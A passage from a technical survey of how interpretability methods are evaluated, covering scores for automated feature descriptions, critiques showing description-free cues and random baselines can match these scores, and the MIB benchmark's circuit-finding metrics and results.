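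A different failure occurred with a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", which the explainer described as "belt". Natural texts that activate the feature contain the word, so responsiveness and purity were high. But a language model asked to write sentences about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature, so clarity was low. A more specific description would fix this. If clarity is high and purity is low, the feature probably has other meanings that the description leaves out.

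Puri and colleagues scored descriptions of 1,000 Gemma Scope features from three sources:

| Source of the descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Tokens the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Activating texts, with improved prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The low clarity of Neuronpedia's descriptions is relevant to AxBench, which took its concepts from Neuronpedia. Clarity fell further, to 0.29, in an SAE with four times as many features, perhaps because narrower features need more precise descriptions. Faithfulness was low for every source, and only about 0.01 for ordinary Gemma 2 neurons. The faithfulness measure doesn't check whether the steered text makes sense, so a model that repeats one word endlessly could still score well.

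Puri and colleagues also looked at descriptions that a model had written for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had trained this model to get high simulation scores. The top 10% of descriptions by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and below average on purity. Optimising for simulation apparently did little to reveal neurons with several meanings.

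### Too narrow, too broad, or only one meaning

The texts an explainer is given partly determine whether its description is too narrow or too broad. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on golden retrievers, at 5 on other dogs and at 1 on other animals. The ten texts with the strongest activations are all about golden retrievers, so the explainer produces "golden retrievers". If it is given texts from the whole range, it may produce "animals". Neither description is right, because the feature responds to all animals but at different strengths, which a short phrase can't express.

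Paulo and colleagues found this pattern when they compared ways of choosing examples. Descriptions written from the strongest activations were better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but missed more of the texts that activate it weakly. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful. On average, sampling from the whole range gave higher detection and fuzzing scores. Many earlier evaluations could not have shown this, because they tested descriptions mainly on strong activations, the same kind of text the explainer had seen.

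If a neuron has several meanings, its strongest examples may all come from one of them. Suppose 60% of the texts that activate a neuron are about cooking and 40% are about chess. A scorer that applies the description "cooking" without error will accept 60% of the activating texts and reject all the non-activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. This is higher than the median detection score of 0.75 above, even though the description leaves out chess entirely. A description of an SAE feature could omit just as much, and the score alone wouldn't reveal it.

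One response is to allow more than one concept per description. Feldhus and Kopf describe PRISM, a method that writes several descriptions for one feature. They also cite evidence that a neuron can represent different concepts at different activation strengths. If so, a list of concepts would be incomplete without the strengths. They would like a standard benchmark of real components with agreed descriptions, similar to what FIND provides for artificial functions.

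### Ratings from people

People could replace the scorer, but most human studies show raters only the images or texts that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. This measures recall but doesn't test inputs that fit the description without activating the neuron. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the correlation between a vision neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across a whole dataset. Labelling every image three times would cost about $600 per description, so they needed a method that required fewer labels.

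Random sampling works badly because most concepts are rare. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none. Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often. They use SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to estimate how likely each image is to contain the concept, and they favour images where both this estimate and the neuron's activation are far from average. They then weight the images to correct for the uneven sampling, so an image that was 50 times as likely to be picked counts for a fiftieth as much. This cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

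Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in a trial. For rare concepts this produces more false sightings than real ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings with a prior estimate, using Bayes' rule. Suppose two raters both report a lizard in an image where the prior probability is 1%:

P(lizard) = 0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

A majority vote would have counted the lizard as certain. If SigLIP's prior had been 50%, the same two ratings would have given a probability of 98%. With SigLIP's estimates as priors, the method needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. Together, the two techniques lowered the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

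The study compared five methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers:

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It came first in this study even though it could use only one concept. The two methods that rely on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two methods write overly specific descriptions because they focus on the strongest activations, and that the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. Linear Explanations instead fits the whole range of activations.

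The winning method also uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, which could give it an unfair advantage when the priors come from SigLIP. It still came first with a uniform prior of 1%, though by a smaller margin, so the bias doesn't explain the ranking. Even the winning correlation is low, partly because the raters made errors, but also because a single concept seems to capture only a small part of what these neurons respond to. In an automated version of the test, letting Linear Explanations use more concepts raised its score on both classifiers.

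### Models that describe their own features

All the methods so far need a separate search or experiment for every feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe a feature directly from its direction. They insert the direction into the model's input as if it were a token, ask what activates the feature, and train the model to answer with the feature's Neuronpedia description. The features come from SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and 1,550 of them are test cases.

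The table gives two scores out of 100. For the first, a judge compares the new description with Neuronpedia's. The second is the simulation score, reported for both SAE features and whole activation vectors, which the models never saw in training.

| Source of the description | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, describing itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
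| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The trained model did much better than a method that copies the description of the most similar feature in the training data, so it had learned to do more than look up descriptions. Its descriptions also had a slightly higher simulation score than the Neuronpedia descriptions it learned from, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the Neuronpedia descriptions.

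Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internals and can therefore explain them better than other models can. However, having compatible vectors may matter more than being the same model. Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. The two models are closely related, and their activations are probably similar enough for one to interpret the other's. The 70B model needed an extra step to translate the smaller model's vectors into its own, and its match with Neuronpedia rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when Li and colleagues trained that step in advance.

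With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B already reached 71% of its final match with Neuronpedia, while Qwen3 8B reached 35%. A researcher could collect careful descriptions of a small share of the features and use the model to describe the rest. However, the model learns to imitate the descriptions it is trained on, and these covered only what activates a feature. Training it to describe what features do would require different labels.

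## Description scores earned without reading the description

Fuzzing, detection and simulation all score a feature's description by how well a language model that reads it can predict the feature's activations. The score measures the quality of the description only if the model needs the description to make those predictions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this with simple rules that use only how the software put the test items together, not the description or the words of the text. On one public set of fuzzing results, such a rule did better than the language models.

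### Counting the marks

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing runs, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit a description. Chen took 1,001 of these runs, covering 500 random SAE features from GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't.

In a text that activates the feature, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. The other texts have no activations, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens in each. This number is the average count of tokens with any activation in the activating texts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software doesn't mark, so the non-activating texts usually have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the activating texts.

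An invented run for the description "words for colours" shows the effect:

| Text, with marks | Activations above zero | Number of marks | Activates the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old «red» door creaked | red 8, door 1 | 1 | yes |
| a bright «green» wool coat | green 9, bright 2 | 1 | yes |
| sky turned «pink» at dusk | pink 5 | 1 | yes |
| with pale «blue» eyes and | blue 7, pale 1 | 1 | yes |
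| the «train» leaves «at» noon | none | 2 | no |
| we «met» him «on» Friday | none | 2 | no |

The four activating texts have 2, 2, 1 and 2 active words. The average is 1.75, so n is 2. Answering "yes" unless a text has two marks gets all six answers right, even if the description is changed to "kitchen utensils".

On the real runs, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models averaged 0.838. The rule requires n, which comes from the activations, so Chen also tried a version without it, which answers "yes" to any text with fewer marks than the highest count in the run. This version scored 0.905, and on 500 new features it scored 0.902 against the language models' 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses n scored 0.981 against their 0.794, but there were too few runs to tell whether the version without n also scored higher than the language models.

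Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by running the scoring software again. The software reproduced the stored order of items in every run, which is good evidence that the marks are right too. However, Chen couldn't confirm which version of the software Neuronpedia had used.

### Peaks in the middle and the strongest texts first

Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91.3% of them peak on the middle token, as all four colour texts do above. A simulator that ignores the description and predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gets an average correlation of 0.732. In fuzzing, answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scores 0.979. Part of that score arises because the software resets its random number generator before it places marks, so the non-activating texts in a run have marks in the same positions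 (the second and fourth words in the table). With random positions, the rule would still score 0.880.

The third cue is in the data that OpenAI released with its neuron descriptions. Each neuron's file lists the five texts with the strongest activations first, then random texts. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for all others. This scored 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, scored 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the file, so it could not have used this cue. But the comparison shows that a prediction can outscore those simulations by using only which texts activate a neuron, without any information about which tokens do.

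Chen separates these two kinds of knowledge by splitting the simulation score r:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between predicted and actual activations within texts, computed after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the predicted and actual averages. The term η² is the share of the variation in the neuron's activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that gives every token in a text the same value can score at most η, which averaged 0.288 on OpenAI's neurons.

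A good description should also help a simulator find the right texts, so credit for that may be deserved. But the gap between two simulators' scores can come mainly from how well they find the right texts. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197 on the same neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts.

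The current version of delphi, which grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work on fuzzing, has a similar problem. It always marks the same position in a non-activating text, so a rule that checks only this position scores 0.978. SAEBench's description test shows texts without marks, so counting marks can't raise the score there.

### Did the language models use the cues?

Because the marks could give away the answers, high scores did not prove that the language models had used the descriptions. To find out whether the models had relied on the marks, Chen gave each non-activating text the marks of an activating text of the same length. The counting rule fell to 0.499 and the middle-token rule to 0.494, both at chance. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, had scored 0.861 in Chen's run with the old marks, and its score changed by only 0.001, so it evidently had not been counting marks.

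The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer available for a retest. In its stored answers, it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. This suggests that the position influenced its answers, though such texts may also be harder to judge. For Llama, the difference was under four points. Neither model was less likely to accept an activating text that happened to have n marks.

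Chen also looked for effects on published rankings. Paulo and colleagues had reported that a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. Matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004, but Llama's scores hadn't reproduced the published gap, so this is weak support for the original ranking. In another test, Jev ranked 49 features in roughly the same order on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on newly cut texts, with a rank correlation of 0.732. To check whether this test could detect a problem, Chen planted a position cue for half the features. The test missed the cue in all 200 attempts, because the cue raised the scores but hardly changed the order. Published rankings may well be right, but Chen's tests could have missed some errors in them.

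### Real and shuffled descriptions

A more direct control is to give the scorer another feature's description. If the score stays the same, it didn't depend on the description. For 49 features, Chen cut new 64-token excerpts from web text. Half contained the feature's peak activation at a random position, and half were chosen at random. Jev's simulations scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, even if the scores are modest. Jev's developer has not disclosed its design or training data, and Chen uses Jev only to show that a scorer can pass this test.

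Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts, which are shorter and have centred peaks. When Chen varied length and centring separately, shortening the excerpts raised the score by 0.084 and centring the peaks lowered it by 0.006.

Models trained as scorers may be more of a concern. Chen trained a small model to predict activations in Neuronpedia's excerpts. It scored 0.526 on new features when trained with descriptions and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them.

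Chen proposes to treat a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best description-free rule on the same items, and if the score with a shuffled description does not. The paper recommends four checks:

1. Report the best description-free rule next to every score.
2. Cut texts at random distances from the peak, and run the model with its usual beginning-of-text token, because GPT-2's feature activations come out badly wrong without it.
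3. Give non-activating texts marks that follow the same distribution as those in activating texts.
4. For simulation, report the part of the score that comes from predictions within texts.

### Metrics that barely react to a description that is too broad

A score that depends on the description may still miss a large error in it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that activates on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of activating pictures that fit the description, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron, is perfect for both "pet" and "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. IoU is 1 for "pet",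 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so the right description scores highest.

They turned this into two tests for 18 metrics. Both tests started from a correct description and the list of inputs that fit it. They removed a random half of those inputs to make the description too narrow, and added random inputs until the list was twice as long to make it too broad. A sound metric's score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often the scores of some of the metrics fell by more than 0.001, averaged over neurons and other units in vision and language models. The last column shows how well each metric ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones in a separate test on units with known concepts, such as the class neurons of an image classifier. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores close to 0.

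| Metric | Fell when too narrow | Fell when too broad | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
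| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |

Only the metrics in the last five rows pass both tests. They also passed both on simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly. Plain accuracy and rank correlation failed both tests.

Rare concepts cause most of the failures. Suppose a feature activates on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half the texts that fit the description don't activate the feature, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995, because the description still correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 texts that don't activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing scores are usually balanced accuracy or AUROC, and SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so this weakness affects those scores.

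Simulation uses correlation, which passes on an ordinary sample but fails on OpenAI's mix of top and random texts. That mix has too few ordinary texts to reveal when a description is too broad, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in OpenAI's best descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already scored descriptions on random texts alone. The scores were much lower, but SAE features still beat the alternatives.

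Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and the last column supports this caution. Precision failed the test for narrow descriptions but ranked known concepts almost as well as F1. The researchers also warn that tests that generate new inputs from a description tend to favour narrow descriptions. These tests rely on the comparison inputs lacking the concept, but some may contain it.

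### Transformers with random weights

If description scores measure what a network has learned, they should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size. In another, they randomised everything except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A third used the weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that "red" had a different vector each time it appeared.

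Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored descriptions for 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing AUROCs for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature that activates only on "red". The description "the word 'red'" is then accurate and easy to score, but its high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything about colours.

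Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that activates only on "red" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight colour words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way. The control had the highest entropy, so a high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, but the measure did separate models that the fuzzing score could not.

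Interpretability researchers mostly accepted the result but disagreed about how much it matters. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter, drawing on comments by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, called the results valid but partly attributed them to the method of describing and scoring features. The commenter also wasn't surprised that SAEs pick up features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random models. They cite earlier work in which description scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and another study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

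Researchers still often treat guessing as the score to beat. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model designed to have interpretable neurons, reports an accuracy of 0.866 for descriptions of those neurons, compared with 0.500 for guessing and 0.565 for an ordinary dense model. The dense model is a much better comparison than guessing, but this kind of score can't show whether the new model's neurons respond to abstract concepts or to single words.

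### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder weights, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

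The table shows results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Variance explained measures reconstruction, and probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a concept.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
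| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a detection test, descriptions of the fully trained SAE's features were right 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the version whose directions stayed near their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

But the baselines are less random than they sound. Detection depends on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines. In both versions with restricted directions, the encoder was still trained. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

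A cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to that start, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to the learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start will almost certainly not have a similarity of 0.8 or more to any given concept, but a feature may be useful with a weaker match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.68, but that limit still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction.

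An empty swap would score 0.5 on RAVEL. At layer 19, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the restricted ones between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama 3 8B, the trained ones scored 0.53 and the restricted ones between 0.48 and 0.52. The restricted baselines match the trained SAEs in those two settings mainly because none of them has much effect. Across all settings, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on RAVEL and 21 of 30 on probing.

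Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the five best features because they anticipated the objection that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of features. The best restricted version was still only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAE. They call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

The doubts about the baselines don't apply to their experiment with artificial data. They built vectors from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared much more often than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. Each SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, at least when the features are this crowded.

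### The same features under different settings

Scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same SAE features repeatedly while changing one setting at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of activating texts, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of a finished description. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

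ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose feature A scores 0.9 on one draw and 0.5 on the next, and feature B does the opposite. The two features average 0.7 on both draws, but their ranking reverses. The ICC would be low because nearly all the variation is within features. ICC values under 0.5 count as poor. Each cell gives the results for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B, a larger open model.

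| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable overall, and fuzzing was poor in every row. Simulation and detection were robust to rewording, but a new draw of texts produced an almost unrelated ranking of features. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Anyone who uses these scores to pick features to steer or study should therefore repeat the scoring first.

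Some inconsistency in scores across corpora is expected, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text, which features specialised to one kind of text can't easily explain.

Together, the four settings accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice among three SAE designs. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that a difference in scores between SAEs from different papers may reflect the settings. Their result depends on which SAEs they compared, because three good designs will differ little in score. They also used only one scoring model and one layer per language model.

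They suggest repeating each evaluation on several random draws, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the best features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. Papers should also report the corpus, the number of texts sampled, the sampling method, the number of draws and the describing model. Passing this check would not rule out Chen's cues, because a cue present under every setting raises scores without making them less stable.

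In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin applied a similar audit to the rest of SAEBench. Chanin repeated the tests with new random seeds, compared the scores with the truth on synthetic SAEs, and checked whether the tests could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. The two tests that delete features from the input of simple classifiers failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them to evaluate SAEs.

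## Evaluating circuits: the MIB circuit track

The tests so far each evaluate a single thing, such as a subspace for a city's continent, a vector for apple trees, or a description of one feature. Circuit researchers look for everything a model uses to do one task, from input to output. They test a circuit by replacing the signals from everything outside it and checking whether the model still behaves the same way. *MIB* has one track that scores methods for finding circuits and a separate track for causal variables, such as the carry in addition.

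### The Mary and John task

Much of this research uses indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small by hand. In the simplified version that Gupta and colleagues use, one part of the circuit finds the name that appears twice, another passes that information on, and a third raises the score of every name except the repeated one.

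The nodes of a circuit are usually MLPs and attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. An edge connects a node to a later node that takes its output as input. Since every node adds its output to the residual stream, a later node's input is a sum with one term for each earlier node. Researchers can cut a single edge by replacing one term in one node's input and leaving that term unchanged for all the other nodes.

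To test a circuit, MIB's software replaces the value on every edge outside it with the value from a counterfactual input. For IOI, this is the same sentence with a third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". The replacement values still carry information about stores and giving, but no name appears twice, so the circuit has to work out the repeated name by itself. The score for a single circuit C is its faithfulness:

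f(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

Here m(N) is the full model's logit (its raw score, before conversion to a probability) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". m(C) is the same difference when only the circuit is intact, and m(∅) is the difference when every edge has its replacement value. If m(N) = 4, m(C) = 3 and m(∅) = 0, faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some of GPT-2's heads lower the score of the right name. A circuit that leaves them out may score "Mary" 5 points above "John" instead of 4, for a faithfulness of 1.25. Faithfulness can also be negative, if "Mary" scores lower relative to "John" in the circuit than in the model with every edge replaced. Because the formula uses only the difference between the two names' scores, a circuit with a faithfulness of exactly 1 could still rank another word above both.

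### Two scores from one curve

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the components that help the model do the task. Others want every component with a strong effect, including those that work against the right answer. MIB has a score for each purpose, and both start from a curve that shows faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them:

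CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

C_k is the circuit that a method proposes when it may keep a share k of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. An invented example with fewer sizes shows how they can disagree:

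| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With straight lines between the points, the four segments of A's curve give a CPR of 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.39 + 0.55 = 1.11 and a CMD of 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.21. Method A has the better CPR and the worse CMD because its medium-sized circuits give the right answer a larger margin than the full model does. If a curve never rises above 1, as with method B, CMD equals 1 − CPR.

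Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges take up half the axis, while those with 1% or fewer, which a person might be able to read, take up a hundredth of it. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 2% of the edges and everything from 5% on would have an excellent CMD of 0.035. A method that recovers nothing even with half the edges would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because its curve must reach 1 when the circuit is the whole model. These values follow from the formulas, and random circuits on GPT-2 get exactly 0.25 for CPR and 0.75 for CMD.

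Circuits can consist of edges, whole nodes or single neurons, so MIB converts them all to a weighted number of edges:

size of C = sum over its edges (u, v) of the share of u's neurons that are in C

Suppose a head in GPT-2 small sends its output of 768 numbers to 40 later nodes. One of its outgoing edges counts as 1 toward the circuit's size, the whole head as 40, and a single neuron of its output as 40/768, or about 0.05. Methods that select whole nodes therefore reach the size limit quickly.

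### How methods choose edges

Most methods give every edge an importance score and keep the highest-scoring edges. For CMD, Mueller and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that harmful edges can enter the circuit too.

Exact activation patching replaces one edge at a time and records how much m changes. It needs a separate run of the model for every edge, and Mueller and colleagues left out anything that took more than a week. They therefore have exact patching results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the two smallest of the track's four ordinary language models.

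Attribution patching estimates the same change for all edges from a small, fixed number of runs:

estimated effect = (original value − counterfactual value) × slope of m at the original value

This works well if m changes linearly between the two values. Suppose an edge carries 4 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual one, and m is 3 for any value above 2 but falls steadily to 0 as the value drops from 2 to 0. Replacing 4 with 0 lowers m by 3, but the estimated effect is 0 because the slope of m at 4 is 0.

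The integrated-gradients version averages the slope over several points from one value to the other. At 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, the slopes are 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 and 0. They average 0.6, which gives an estimate of 2.4, much closer to the true 3. One variant takes these steps only at the model's input and the model computes the rest, so five steps need about five runs. Another takes them separately at every layer, so it would need about 160 runs for a 32-layer model.

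These methods score each edge as if the others stayed in place, whereas methods that learn a mask consider many edges together. MIB includes one such method, uniform gradient sampling, which gives each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. It replaces many edges partly or fully at once, and adjusts the probabilities to keep the output close to the full model's while using few edges. It needs too much memory to run on the larger models with an 80-gigabyte processor, even with one example at a time.

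Information flow routes, which uses less compute, makes no interventions. It treats an edge as important if the earlier node's output resembles the later node's input.

### Results by task and model

Besides IOI, the track uses addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions split into easy and hard parts. The table shows CMD, where lower is better.

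| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen 0.5B | IOI, Llama 8B | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Llama | Easy science, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
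| Integrated gradients, input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, every layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients, neurons | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

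The best methods do far better than random circuits on every task. On GPT-2, for example, attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The scores on IOI and arithmetic leave little room for improvement, but the best score on the harder science questions is 0.18. Mueller and colleagues rate the input version of integrated gradients best overall, but plain attribution patching beats both versions of integrated gradients on those science questions, so the better approximation doesn't always produce the better circuit.

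The results also depend on which replacement values a method uses while it searches. Attribution patching scored 0.03 on GPT-2 with counterfactual values but 0.29 with average ones. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the test itself uses counterfactual values.

CPR gives a similar ranking, but its highest values are odd. The input version of integrated gradients reached 3.20 for IOI on Gemma 2 2B, which means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits may help someone strengthen the behaviour, but they explain what Gemma does less well than circuits with a CPR close to 1.

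### The 2025 shared task

Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered this track of the BlackboxNLP shared task. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in two ways. Their parallel version averages the scores from plain attribution patching and both kinds of integrated gradients, and their sequential version initializes a learned mask with scores from a fast method. A hybrid of the two had a CPR of 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Qwen, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for integrated gradients at the input.

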